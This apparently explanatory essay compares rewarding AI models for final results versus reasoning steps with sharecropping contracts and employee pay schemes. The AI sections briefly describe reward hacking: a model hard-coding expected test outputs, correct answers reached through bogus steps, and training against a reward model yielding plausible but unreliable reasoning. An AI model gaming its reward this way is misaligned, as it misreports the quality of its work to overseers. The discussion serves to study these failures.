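# Rewarding AI models for results or for steps: choosing by the cost of measuring each

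## Two things a training reward can pay for

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. An overseer (a person, a program or another model) measures each attempt and gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use this method to improve reasoning and to train agents that carry out long jobs on a computer. They can reward the result of the work, such as the final answer to a calculation, or the steps the model took to reach it. In either case, someone or something has to measure the work, which takes money, time or computing power.

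### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. A complete run, from the prompt to the final result, is an attempt (papers also say rollout or trajectory). Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, sets out a simple rule for learning from an attempt, which goes by the name REINFORCE. Once the overseer has fixed the reward R, the algorithm moves the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction

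$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the probability the model gave to token y_t, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. The gradient ∇ of log π is the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. The baseline b is roughly the reward that attempts at this prompt usually get. The update raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the attempt's reward is above the baseline, and lowers it if the reward is below.

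Saying that a reward "pays" a model is therefore a figure of speech, because the model receives nothing it can keep or spend. A worker who hears the terms of a bonus can change behaviour before the job starts, whereas a model changes when an algorithm adjusts its parameters after an attempt. That adjustment makes whatever produced the rewarded attempt more likely, including parts of it that nobody meant to encourage. Some models may come to pursue reward for its own sake, because the text they were trained on earlier discusses rewards, but the formula doesn't require it. The figure of speech is still fair in that developers get more of whatever their measurement picks out.

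### One problem, scored both ways

Take a school problem. In a survey of 64 pupils, 10 walk all the way to school and 6 walk part of the way. The school has 600 pupils, and the same share of them walks. Each walker gets 2 reflective badges, and the school wants 20 spares. How many badges should it buy? A sound solution has five steps:

1. 10 + 6 = 16 pupils in the survey walk.
2. 16/64 = 1/4, dividing top and bottom by 16.
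3. 600 × 1/4 = 150 walkers in the school.
4. 150 × 2 = 300 badges.
5. 300 + 20 = 320 badges.

Suppose a model makes three attempts at this problem. On the first, it produces this solution. On the second, it writes the same solution except at step 2, where it reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 in each number. This method is invalid, but the answer is still 320. On the third, it gets the first four steps right and then adds 300 and 20 to get 340.

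| Attempt | Final answer | Outcome reward | Correct steps, each judged alone | Steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 320 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cancels digits in step 2 | 320 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Adds wrongly in step 5 | 340 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, while a process reward is given to individual steps based on the steps themselves. The last two columns show that a process reward can count incorrect steps in different ways. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to find the first major mistake and treated every step from there on as incorrect. This method scores the digit-canceller far below the bad adder, whereas judging each step alone scores them equally.

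With outcome rewards and a baseline of 1/2, the formula gives both the sound attempt and the digit-cancelling attempt a weight of +1/2, so the update reinforces the bogus cancellation along with the four good steps around it. The attempt that ended in 340 gets −1/2, so its four correct steps become less likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused an attempt's success or failure. With an outcome reward, the algorithm can solve it only statistically, over many attempts. Cancelling digits gives wrong answers for almost every other fraction, so attempts that use it on other problems will usually fail. A process reward provides the information immediately, and an algorithm that applies each score to its own step can make step 2 less likely without penalizing the other steps.

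An attempt that earns the reward although the work is wrong is a false positive. Uesato and colleagues give the real example of a model asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly worked out six a day, then said that there are 2 days in a day, multiplied by two and got the right answer of 12. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of false positive, based on four annotators' study of solutions from a small model trained on outcome reward. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, which the paper illustrates by cancelling the 6s in 16/64. In 21 more, which it calls miracle steps, the derivation broke down and the correct expression then appeared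 with nothing leading to it. Some of the rest are mild, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for |x|.

Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on who measures it and how. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and judged the reasoning flawed in 50 to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. It used a cut-off of 0.8 on a reasoning score, and a more lenient cut-off would lower these percentages. For larger models, Mang and colleagues report 4 false positives in 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 in 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. They chose the 32 test questions because whenever their small model had answered them correctly, its work had been faulty. The results therefore show that strong models also reach correct answers through faulty work,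 but provide little evidence of how often they do so on ordinary questions.

### What does the measuring

Rewards for results usually come from a verifier, a procedure that decides whether a result is acceptable. A verifier can be an answer key, a test suite that compares a program's output with the expected output, or a checker for formal proofs. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining rewards for results and for steps, describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to cheat when the verifier is trustworthy, but sparse, since each whole attempt gets only one number.

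Steps are harder to check with a program. In the badge problem, software that tested only the equation in each line would pass 16/64 = 1/4, because the equation is true even though the reason given for it is wrong. Uesato and colleagues therefore paid for human labels and used them to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of an attempt. They also trained a second model on a cheaper label, whether the attempt's final answer was correct. It also scores every step, but its scores estimate the chance of eventual success, so a score for each step doesn't mean that anyone judged the steps.

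Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps a model writes may not match the computation inside the network, so a process reward measures only the written steps.

In some tasks, the developer wants the reasoning itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a reward for final answers cannot apply to theorem proving, where the goal is the derivation and there may be no number to compare. They trained a model to read whole proofs and grade them 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The distinction between an outcome reward and a process reward depends on what the developer counts as the result, and it hardly exists for proofs, because the model grades the finished result by examining its steps.

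Both kinds of measurement can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a model asked to write a program can write one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. A PRM is also a trained model and makes errors, and Bista warns that if it favours plausible-looking steps, training against it may produce a model that sounds right but is less reliable. The term "false positive" describes a single attempt, whereas "reward hacking" describes the model's behaviour, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to cheat.

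### Two meanings of "process"

The literature uses "process supervision" for two very different practices. One is checking whether a step is correct, meaning that it is true and follows from what came before. Examples are the work on school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues and the comparison on harder problems in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, by Lightman and colleagues. The other is foresight approval, in which an overseer rewards an action because it looks good, without waiting for its consequences.

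The badge problem shows the difference between a correct step and a useful one. Suppose a model inserts the line 64 − 16 = 48. The line is true, so a correctness checker would accept it. But it contributes nothing to the answer, so an overseer asked whether it was a useful next move would say no. The difference is greater with agents. If an agent that has to reduce a company's computing bill proposes deleting an old database, the overseer has no equation to check and must judge whether deleting it is wise.

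*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives foresight approval a strict definition, under which the approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. A reward based on observed consequences can reinforce plans that scored well for reasons no overseer understood. MONA combines this approval with training that optimises each action only for its own immediate reward. The definition excludes Monte Carlo step labels, a common and cheap way to score steps, because they are computed from outcomes. Software continues from a step many times and counts how often the final answer is right. In the discussion under *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a MONA co-author treats it as a separate choice whether an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. If a developer rewards steps but still gives earlier actions that credit, training can still favour long plans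 whose reward comes at the end.

Specialists have also struggled with this distinction. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, recounts that he misunderstood a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, until well into a 7,000-word exchange of comments. He thought it depended on limiting the model's hidden thinking. But the proposal allowed a model to brainstorm unseen for five hours and then propose an email. This would still count as process-based as long as the model was cut off from the outside world while it thought and the auditors judged the email before anyone sent it. Byrnes had at first thought the label was "almost a shell game", since each printed step is itself the outcome of a process nobody has inspected. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to step-checking in mathematics, because every process reward is an outcome reward for the smaller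 steps the overseer doesn't inspect.

### Where the debate came from

The argument for supervising process entered wide discussion in April 2022, with an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun for Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum, from systems optimised as a whole for their final results to systems made of steps that people understand and supervise directly. The essay covers both meanings of process. It describes direct supervision of reasoning steps, and also a business adviser trained on decisions that look good to a supervisor before the outcome is known, rather than decisions that look good in hindsight.

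They gave two reasons for preferring process. The first was that the outcomes of many important tasks arrive too late to use in training. A thirty-year forecast takes thirty years to score, and policy advice and theoretical research are not much better. But people trust some work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood. If a long task can be broken into short ones that a person can judge, training doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. The second was that outcome measures are stand-ins for what people want, and a sufficiently capable system will raise the measure in whatever way is easiest, even if that means compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

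Both arguments assume that long tasks can be broken into parts that people can judge, which Stuhlmüller and Byun did not claim to have shown. They conceded that structured systems had lost to systems trained end to end in computer vision and language processing, and they called the contest between the two approaches "up in the air". One reader objected that anyone running a process-based system would be under strong pressure to tune it for the final metric.

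*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks now relies on outcome rewards alone. Shao and colleagues credit these rewards with raising language models from poor to near-perfect scores, within a year, on mathematics contests that grade only the final answer. But these successes came on tasks with an answer key, and the 2022 case was strongest for tasks without one. Process rewards are also still in use. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process reward models a key component of language models, both for training and for reasoning at inference time, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists both kinds of reward as common in training agents.

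### Which measurement to buy

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. This is a sensible way to start sorting tasks, but it doesn't settle the many cases where measuring the result is slow, is expensive or lets bad work through, and checking the steps has the same problems to different degrees. In their experiment, labelling a question with its final answer took 1 to 4 tokens of text and supplying a full worked solution took hundreds, but the final-answer label would have passed the face-mask solution.

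So the two rewards are better compared by how much their measurements cost and which errors those measurements typically miss. Both vary from task to task, and a developer has to decide which measurement to buy, and how much of it, for a given task and budget.

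## How landowners choose between wages, crop shares and fixed rent

Like people who train AI models, landowners who don't farm their own land have to choose what to measure. They can hire a labourer for a wage, take a share of a tenant's crop, or let the land for a fixed rent. Economists have argued about this choice since Adam Smith and have tested their explanations on thousands of leases.

### Three contracts and what each measures

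Ghatak (2015), in *Notes on Theories of Sharecropping Tenancy and their Empirical Implications*, puts all three contracts into one formula. If the harvest is worth Y, the person who works the land receives

$$y = sY - R$$

and the landowner gets the rest. Here s is the worker's share of the crop and R is a fixed payment to the landowner. Under a fixed rent, s is 1 and R is positive. Under sharecropping, s lies between 0 and 1. Under a wage, s is 0 and R is negative, which means that the landowner pays the worker.

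A labourer on a wage earns the same whatever the harvest, so the landowner has to check the labour itself, which economists call input monitoring. Ghatak contrasts harvesting, which an overseer can easily watch, with applying fertiliser and controlling water, which take care and judgement and are harder to monitor. A landowner who takes a share of the crop has to measure the harvest, which is output monitoring. A landowner who charges a fixed rent measures neither and only has to collect the money. A wage resembles a process reward, and a crop share resembles an outcome reward. A fixed rent has no counterpart in training, because a reward has to measure something.

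Old French contracts suggest that the difficulty of supervising workers affected the choice. *Insurance and Incentives in Sharecropping* (Braido, 2003), a survey of the research, describes Philip Hoffman's study of 83 contracts from 1533 to 1633. The further away the land was, the more likely owners were to choose a share over a wage, and a fixed rent over a share. Owners generally preferred tenants, but vineyard owners more often hired labour. Cutting vines very short produces a bigger crop that season but smaller ones afterwards. Hoffman argued that vineyards needed their owners nearby in any case, which made the work easy to supervise.

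### The complaint against sharecropping

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that a sharecropper had no reason to invest savings in the land, because the lord "who laid out nothing, was to get one-half" of the produce. Alfred Marshall extended the argument to all labour and capital in 1890. Suppose a day's work costs a tenant 10 dollars in effort and would add 15 dollars to the crop. The work is worth doing, but a tenant who keeps half the crop would get only 7.50 dollars for it, so he won't do it. He will do only work that adds at least twice its cost to the crop.

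Comparing farms is a poor way to test this. Radwan Shaban found that Indian farmers produced 16.3% more per acre on land they owned than on land they sharecropped, after adjusting for irrigation, plot value and some soil characteristics. But Braido argues that owners tend to keep the better land, that much of what makes it better isn't recorded, and that farmers gain more from putting extra work into good land.

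An experiment in Uganda, run with the charity BRAC, avoided this problem by changing the contracts at random (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019, *Moral Hazard*). BRAC leased plots to 304 women for half the crop. After the tenants had signed, it raised their share to 75% in randomly chosen villages. These tenants used more than twice as much fertiliser as those who stayed on half, and produced 60% more. In other villages, tenants still kept half but received extra money that didn't depend on the crop, and their output did not rise significantly. The incentive therefore explains the increase better than the extra income does. About half of the gain came from using more inputs and half from taking more risk, for example by planting crops with less certain yields.

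Short leases may explain why sharecropping has lasted even though it discourages effort so much. D. Gale Johnson suggested in 1950 that they keep tenants working, because a landowner who could let the land for cash will not renew a sharecropper's lease unless the share brings in about as much. But the threat of losing the lease depends on what the landowner can see, which is mainly the crop. Short leases also give tenants less reason to look after the soil, since they may have to leave next year.

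### Sharing the risk of a bad harvest

In the late 1960s Steven Cheung defended sharecropping on different grounds. Weather and pests make harvests uncertain, and a tenant who owes a fixed rent bears all of that risk, while a sharecropper splits it with the landowner. Cheung assumed that landowners could monitor their tenants, so the contract could specify how much work the tenant had to do and Marshall's problem would disappear. In Ghatak's version of this theory, the tenant's share depends only on how much each party dislikes risk, and if they dislike it equally, each takes half.

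This defence requires the landowner to measure both the labour and the crop. David Newbery and Joseph Reid also pointed out that a tenant could spread the risk without a share contract, by renting part of the land and working the rest for a wage. Their argument holds if yields are proportional to the land and labour used and the wage is certain.

Joseph Stiglitz dropped the assumption of monitoring in 1974. If the landowner can't see effort, a tenant needs a large share as an incentive and a small one as insurance. When the landowner is indifferent to risk, Ghatak's version gives the best compromise as

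$$s^* = \frac{1}{1 + c\,a\,\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the harvest, a is the tenant's dislike of risk, and c measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. The tenant's share should therefore be smaller where harvests vary more. If tenants are indifferent to risk (a = 0), they should keep the whole crop and pay a fixed rent.

### Adding the soil

In these theories, the tenant's effort is the only thing the landowner has trouble controlling. In 1992, Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck added the tenant's use of the soil. A lease specifies the number of acres but not the moisture or nutrients in them, and a tenant can use these up to get a bigger crop this year. *What Explains The Rising Popularity of Cash Renting?* (Allen and Borchers, 2013) sets out a simple version of the model.

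Let h(e, l) be the value of the crop, where e is the tenant's effort and l is the amount of soil fertility and moisture used. Effort costs w per unit. Using the soil costs r per unit in lost future crops, but the tenant bears only part of this cost, r′, because someone else may be farming the land by then. A tenant who pays a fixed rent chooses e and l to maximise

$$h(e,l) - we - r'l$$

while a tenant with a share s of the crop maximises

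$$s\,h(e,l) - we - r'l$$

The renter keeps working until one more unit of effort adds exactly w to the crop, and keeps drawing on the soil until one more unit adds exactly r′. The sharecropper receives only the fraction s of any addition, so these stopping points rise to w/s and r′/s. Each further unit of effort or soil adds less than the one before. The sharecropper therefore stops sooner on both. (The argument is simplest if effort and soil don't affect each other's productivity.)

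Under a fixed rent, effort is at its best level, because the tenant does all the work and keeps everything it produces. But the tenant also damages the soil, because r′ is below r. Sharing the crop reduces effort, as Marshall objected, but in this model it also reduces the damage to the soil. Under a wage, s is 0, so the worker gains nothing from exhausting the soil or from working hard, and the landowner has to supervise to get any effort.

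Neither party in this model dislikes risk, so insurance does not affect the result. But sharing has another drawback. A sharecropper who is due 60% of the crop and hides $100 of grain gains $40 that belongs to the landowner, whereas a cash renter keeps the whole crop and gains nothing by hiding it. The landowner therefore has to measure a shared crop. *Customs and Incentives in Contracts* (Allen and Lueck, 2007) describes how some farmers made this easy. Landowners and tenants took alternate wagonloads, or farmers harvested two rows in every four so that the landowner could check by driving past.

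### One field under a rent and under a share

Suppose the crop on a field is worth 40√e + 40√l dollars, where e is units of effort and l is units of soil use. Each unit of either costs 2 dollars, but the tenant bears only 1 dollar of the cost of each unit of soil use. One more unit of effort adds about 20/√e dollars to the crop's value, and one more unit of soil use adds about 20/√l dollars.

A cash renter works until 20/√e = 2, at 100 units of effort, and uses soil until 20/√l = 1, at 400 units. A tenant with a 60% share stops working when 0.6 × 20/√e = 2, at 36 units of effort, and stops using soil when 0.6 × 20/√l = 1, at 144 units. The last column of the table subtracts the full cost of effort and soil, whoever bears it.

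| Contract | Effort | Soil used | Crop (dollars) | Full cost (dollars) | Net value (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with nothing hidden | 100 | 100 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Fixed rent | 100 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 60% share to the tenant | 36 | 144 | 720 | 360 | 360 |
| 50% share to the tenant | 25 | 100 | 600 | 250 | 350 |

The fixed rent produces the biggest harvest but the lowest net value, so anyone who judged these contracts by this year's crop would choose the worst one.

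The best share in this example is 60%, which is worth 160 dollars more than a fixed rent before subtracting the cost of measuring and dividing the crop. If that cost is more than 160 dollars, a fixed rent is better. The choice also depends on how easily the tenant can pass on the cost of the soil. If the tenant bore 1.60 of the 2 dollars, a tenant paying fixed rent would use only about 156 units of soil. The best share would then beat a fixed rent by less than 8 dollars, so even a small measuring cost would make a fixed rent better.

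### What the leases show

Allen and Lueck first tested the model on 3,432 leases from Nebraska and South Dakota. Grain is easy to measure because farmers sell it publicly at local elevators, but they usually sell hay privately. Irrigation makes it harder to exhaust the soil, and land near a city has other uses, so its owner worries less about the soil. The model therefore predicts that fixed rents will be more common for hay, irrigated land and land near cities, and Braido reports that the results supported it.

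The model also helps explain the size of the shares. In their 2007 paper, Allen and Lueck give the tenant's best share as 1/2 + 1/(2m), where m is the true soil cost divided by the part the tenant bears. Under this formula the share never falls below half, and few tenants in their surveys received less. The formula assumes that both parties treat the effect of the share on effort and soil as constant, which Allen and Lueck concede is technically false. For the field above, the formula gives 75% instead of 60%, because soil use there responds four times as strongly to the share as effort does.

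Inputs such as seed and fertiliser provide a more convincing test. A tenant who pays for all the fertiliser but gets only 60% of the extra crop uses too little. If the landowner pays 40% of the bill, the tenant's share of the cost matches their share of the crop, and they no longer have a reason to underuse it. Allen and Lueck (1993), in *Transaction Costs and the Design of Cropshare Contracts*, showed that tenants should either pay for an input alone or split its cost in the same proportion as the crop. But splitting costs gives the tenant a reason to overstate them. Braido reports that landowners more often shared the cost of inputs bought on the market than of inputs the farmer supplied, which are harder to measure. For corn and soybeans in Nebraska and South Dakota, half shares dominated where landowners split the input costs, but made up barely 20% of share leases where they didn't.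 This fits the model, because a tenant who pays for more inputs alone needs a bigger share of the crop to use enough of them.

Allen and Lueck (1999) tested risk sharing directly in *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, using more than 4,000 contracts from British Columbia, Louisiana, Nebraska and South Dakota. For the three American states, they measured how much each crop's yield varied from year to year in the area around the farm, and estimated 46 equations for whether a lease was a crop share or a cash rent. If sharing is insurance, it should be more common where yields vary more. None of the 46 estimates showed a statistically significant effect in that direction, and 11 showed one in the opposite direction. Some of the Louisiana samples were very small (18 leases for corn), but the Midwestern ones ranged from 226 to 1,378 leases. Louisiana sugarcane yields, for example, were among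 the most stable in the data, yet 78% of the sugarcane leases were crop shares.

Allen and Lueck explain the opposite effect by theft. Where harvests vary a lot, a tenant who hides part of the crop can more easily blame the weather for the shortfall, so measuring the crop properly costs more. This is plausible, but their equations don't include a measure of how much tenants hid. Another explanation, which also counts against the insurance theory, comes from C. H. Hanumantha Rao. He argued in 1971 that a farmer's decisions matter more where conditions are uncertain, so the person making them should keep the gains. Canice Prendergast later applied this idea to employers.

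### No-till farming and the move to cash rent

A change in farming methods provided another test. Farmers traditionally plough and rake a field several times to kill weeds and prepare it for seed. Tilling also dries the soil and reduces its nitrogen, and the tenant decides how deep and how often to do it. In no-till farming, the farmer plants through the remains of the last crop and controls weeds with chemicals, so a tenant has much less opportunity to exhaust the soil. In the model, r′ moves closer to r, which weakens the main reason for sharing the crop.

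Allen and Borchers report in a 2013 manuscript that American farmers widely adopted no-till in the same years that cash rents replaced crop shares. Around 2000, cash leases covered just over twice as many acres as share leases, and a decade later, four to five times as many. For corn, cash leases rose from 52% of leased acreage in 1996 to 70% in 2010. No-till spread fastest in durum wheat, from about 20% of acreage in the late 1990s to about 90% a decade later.

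The manuscript contains no regressions, so it can't rule out that the two trends rose together for unrelated reasons. The published version, *Conservation Practices and the Growth of US Cash Rent Leases* (Allen and Borchers, 2016), tests several explanations on field-level data from the US Department of Agriculture. It reports strong support for the change in tillage, some evidence that more corporate farming also contributed, and no evidence for changes in risk, attitudes to risk or insurance cover. But some of the influence may run the other way, from lease to tillage. Walters and Young (2011), in *Landlord influence on soil conservation practice adoption*, found that having a cash lease was among the strongest predictors of whether tenants thought their landlords supported no-till.

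The extent to which tenants damage the soil is less clear. In 1996 data summarized in the Economic Research Service's *Land Tenure and the Adoption of Conservation Practices* (2001), cash renters were less likely than owners to use conservation tillage, but share renters were not, which fits the model well. But Burnett, Szmurlo and Callahan (2024), in *Farmland Rental and Conservation Practice Adoption*, found little systematic difference between fields farmed by their owners and fields rented for cash across five crops between 2011 and 2021. They suggest that many tenants expect to stay, since about 28% of rented farmland had been with the same tenant for more than ten years, and that a bad reputation hurts tenants in a small community. Soil tests in the Ugandan experiment, which covered only two growing seasons, found no damage from the larger share.

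These findings are consistent with the model, since landowners who follow it would choose cash rents where they trusted the tenant or where the soil was hard to damage. But they also suggest that long tenancies and reputation can protect the soil without anyone measuring it.

### Paying for supervision

Marshall assumes that the landowner can't watch the tenant, and Cheung assumes that watching is easy. In practice, supervision takes time and effort, and the amount varies. Jacoby and Mansuri (2009), in *Incentives, supervision, and sharecropper productivity*, collected data on how often landlords in rural Pakistan monitored their share tenants. They found that supervised tenants were significantly more productive than unsupervised ones, after allowing for the possibility that landlords supervised particular kinds of tenant.

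So two tenants with the same crop share can work differently, and comparing shares alone would not show why. The working-paper version, Jacoby and Mansuri (2007), adds that how closely landlords supervised, and which contract they offered, depended heavily on the cost of supervision. A landlord who measures the crop can still monitor some inputs where doing so is cheap.

### The case for risk

The evidence against risk sharing may be misleading if tenants who don't mind risk tend to take the riskiest land. These tenants need little insurance and will often pay a fixed rent, so risky land will appear to discourage sharing even if the need for insurance influences every contract. Ackerberg and Botticini (2002), in *Endogenous Matching and the Empirical Determinants of Contract Form*, allowed for this matching in contracts from Renaissance Tuscany and found that tenants' dislike of risk did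 appear to influence the contract. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred attitudes to risk from wealth, and poor tenants may also choose shares because they can't pay rent in advance.

Arnold, Yu and Taylor (2020), in *Crop Share or Cash Rent*, matched 133 Kansas tenants with their landowners and asked both to rate their willingness to take financial risks on a ten-point scale. Each extra point for the landowner made a fixed cash rent about 7 to 8 percentage points less likely, and each extra point for the tenant made it about 6 to 7 points more likely. Both results fit the risk-sharing explanation. The sample is small and comes from one state, and earlier studies they list have conflicting results on whether variable yields encourage sharing.

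Other studies point to money or to a mixture of causes. Bierlen, Parsch and Dixon, in *How Cropland Contract Type and Term Decisions are Made*, found that tenants' finances helped explain leases in Arkansas, and rejected risk as an explanation. Braido reports that Pierre Dubois's study of the Philippines rejected pure risk sharing and pure measurement cost as explanations, but supported a trade-off between this year's output and the land's fertility.

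Attitudes to risk probably affect some leases, but they don't explain well why the same farmer would hold both crop-share and fixed-rent leases, as 23 to 24% of farmers did in Louisiana and in Nebraska and South Dakota. Differences between crops and fields are a more natural explanation.

They also can't easily explain how farmers lease other things. Allen and Lueck found no lease in British Columbia or Louisiana in which a farmer paid for a tractor or a barn with part of the crop, though such leases might exist if sharing were mainly insurance. Farmers who lease machinery usually pay by the day or by the metered engine hour. Most own their machines, partly because a meter doesn't record whether someone overheated the engine. Landowners almost never rent out pasture for a share either, because the product is the herd's weight gain, which is hard to measure and divide. For both land and machinery,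 the form of payment depends on which quantities are easy to measure and which unmeasured ones the user can deplete.

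## When employers pay for work done and when for results

Employers, like landowners, can pay for work or for results. A shop that hires an assistant by the hour pays for work, and a clothing firm that pays a machinist by the shirt pays for results. Lazear (1986), in *Incentive Contracts*, calls pay a salary if it depends only on the worker's input and a piece rate if it depends only on output. Economists call whoever pays for the work the principal and whoever does it the agent. Most later theories start either from the fact that jobs often contain several tasks or from the fact that the worker may know better than the employer which task needs doing.

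### What a salary pays for

In Lazear's basic model, output is the sum of effort and luck. Workers who keep everything they produce, like tenants on a fixed rent, put in the efficient amount of effort. A salary can achieve the same result. Lazear imagines an employer who can measure the calories a worker burns but can't separate that worker's output from everyone else's. If the employer pays a dollar per unit of effort, the worker puts in the same efficient amount, and bad luck doesn't reduce the pay. When both effort and output can be measured accurately, the employer can therefore choose between them by the cost of measurement. In a companion article, *Salaries and Piece Rates*, Lazear includes monitoring costs among the main factors in a firm's choice between the two kinds of pay.

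Most salaries pay for hours, a rough guide to effort. An hourly wage gives people a reason to turn up but not to work hard. Under a piece rate, someone paid by the shirt has a reason to sew quickly, even if the quality suffers. If the employer can't see the quality of the work, Lazear recommends paying by the hour, which removes the reason to rush. But this works only if the employer can monitor effort cheaply.

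Lazear shows that firms paying piece rates may also attract the most able workers, while others choose firms that pay salaries. Comparing output at the two kinds of firm would therefore exaggerate how much piece rates increase effort. This selection doesn't occur in AI training, because the developer rewards a model it already has.

Lazear distinguishes two reasons why monitoring work can fail. The person paying may be unable to see the work, as when a taxi company can't tell whether its driver is asleep in the cab. Or they may see the work but not know enough to judge it, as when a car owner watches a mechanic replace five parts and still doesn't know whether the car needed them. Better surveillance would help only with the first problem.

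### Canada and Armenia

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) builds a theory on the car owner's problem. Its example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions itself, checks that the local manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it has little idea what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager. It ties the manager's pay to the project's profit because the manager might otherwise choose whatever was most pleasant.

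Stiglitz's trade-off between incentives and insurance predicts the reverse, with more salary in Armenia because profits are less predictable there. Prendergast leaves this effect out of his model by assuming that nobody in it minds risk.

Suppose there are two ways to run a project. The company considers them equally good, but the profit from each could turn out higher or lower than expected, with standard deviation σ. The manager knows which is better. If the profits are independent and normally distributed, letting the manager take the better option raises the average profit by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Paying for output is then worthwhile if

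$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} > m_y - m_e + \frac{B}{2}$$

where m_y is the cost of measuring output, m_e is the cost of monitoring work, and B is a small personal benefit the manager gets from one of the options. Say that measuring output costs 10,000 dollars more and B is negligible. The company should pay for output if σ is above about 17,700 dollars. With three options, the manager's knowledge is worth about 0.85σ, and the threshold falls to about 11,800 dollars. Output pay therefore suits complicated jobs as well as unpredictable ones. There can also be a middle range, in which the company rules out the least promising option, lets the manager choose among the others, and still pays for work.

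Prendergast assumes that output costs more to measure than work, and he uses the extra cost to represent every drawback of output pay. Autor (2003), in *Lecture Note*, a set of teaching notes on these theories, remarks that whether this assumption is true depends on the setting. It is false for arithmetic problems with an answer key. If output is cheaper to measure and B is small, output pay is the better choice in this model, however predictable the work is.

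Another difference is that the Armenian manager already knows which option is better, whereas a model in training often has to try both to find out. An outcome reward can still help when the overseer doesn't know the right steps, but the developer has to pay for the compute used in failed attempts.

The evidence supports some parts of the theory more than others. Prendergast lists eleven studies of executives' pay. Three found less performance pay where risk was higher, three found more, and five found no clear relationship. In franchising, where the person running the shop keeps most of the profit, three of five studies found more franchises in riskier settings and none found fewer. He also lists eight studies of monitoring costs, including two of the five franchising studies. All eight found more franchising where shops were harder for head office to monitor, for example because they were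 far away or in thinly populated areas. This supports the claim that firms pay for results when work is expensive to monitor. The claim that firms leave decisions to workers because they don't know what the workers should do is harder to test, since researchers rarely observe how much freedom a worker has.

### When results are easier to falsify

Prendergast's advice can reverse if uncertainty also makes results easier to manipulate. Accounting in Armenia may be less standardised, and a manager who enjoys running a failing project could falsify the accounts to keep it alive. A surgeon whose pay depends on death rates could refuse risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice this with appendectomies but might not with experimental surgery, which has no settled guidelines. The employer may then do better to pay for results when the work is familiar and monitor the work when it isn't.

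He also calculates how far output pay should fall when agents can fake results. Let e units of real work cost the agent ce²/2, and let b units of faked output cost Kb²/2. The best piece rate is

$$\frac{1}{1 + c/K}$$

The agent should keep half of each extra dollar of measured output if real work costs as much as faking, and a fifth if it costs four times as much.

In Prendergast's algebra, the reversal can hold only over a limited range. Poor measurement can waste no more than the value of the manager's effort, while the value of picking the right project keeps growing with uncertainty. But the algebra assumes that poor measurement distorts only the reward for effort, and doctored accounts could also make the wrong project look like the right one.

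### A measure that pays at the wrong times

A performance measure can go wrong even when no one commits fraud. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than what the employer values. Suppose a firm wants long-run profit but can measure only this month's. On half of all days, a salesperson meets new customers who may return for years, and one more unit of effort adds 10 dollars to long-run profit but only 5 to this month's. On the other days, the customers would have bought next month anyway, so one more unit of effort adds 10 dollars to this month's profit but only 5 to long-run profit. The salesperson can tell which kind of day it is, but the firm can't.

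Let V_e be what one more unit of effort adds to the value the firm cares about, and P_e what it adds to the measure. Suppose that e units of effort cost the salesperson e²/2, so each further unit costs about e. At a piece rate of β, the salesperson works until the pay for one more unit equals its cost, so e = βP_e. Putting this into the average value of the work minus its cost gives

$$E\left[V_e e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\right] = \beta E[V_e P_e] - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 E[P_e^2]$$

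where E denotes an average over days. This is highest when its slope with respect to β is zero, which gives Baker's formula:

$$\beta^* = \frac{E[V_e P_e]}{E[P_e^2]}$$

In the example, V_e P_e is 50 on both kinds of day. P_e² is 25 on one and 100 on the other, for an average of 62.5. The best piece rate is therefore 50/62.5 = 0.8. (For other effort costs, the formula is an approximation.)

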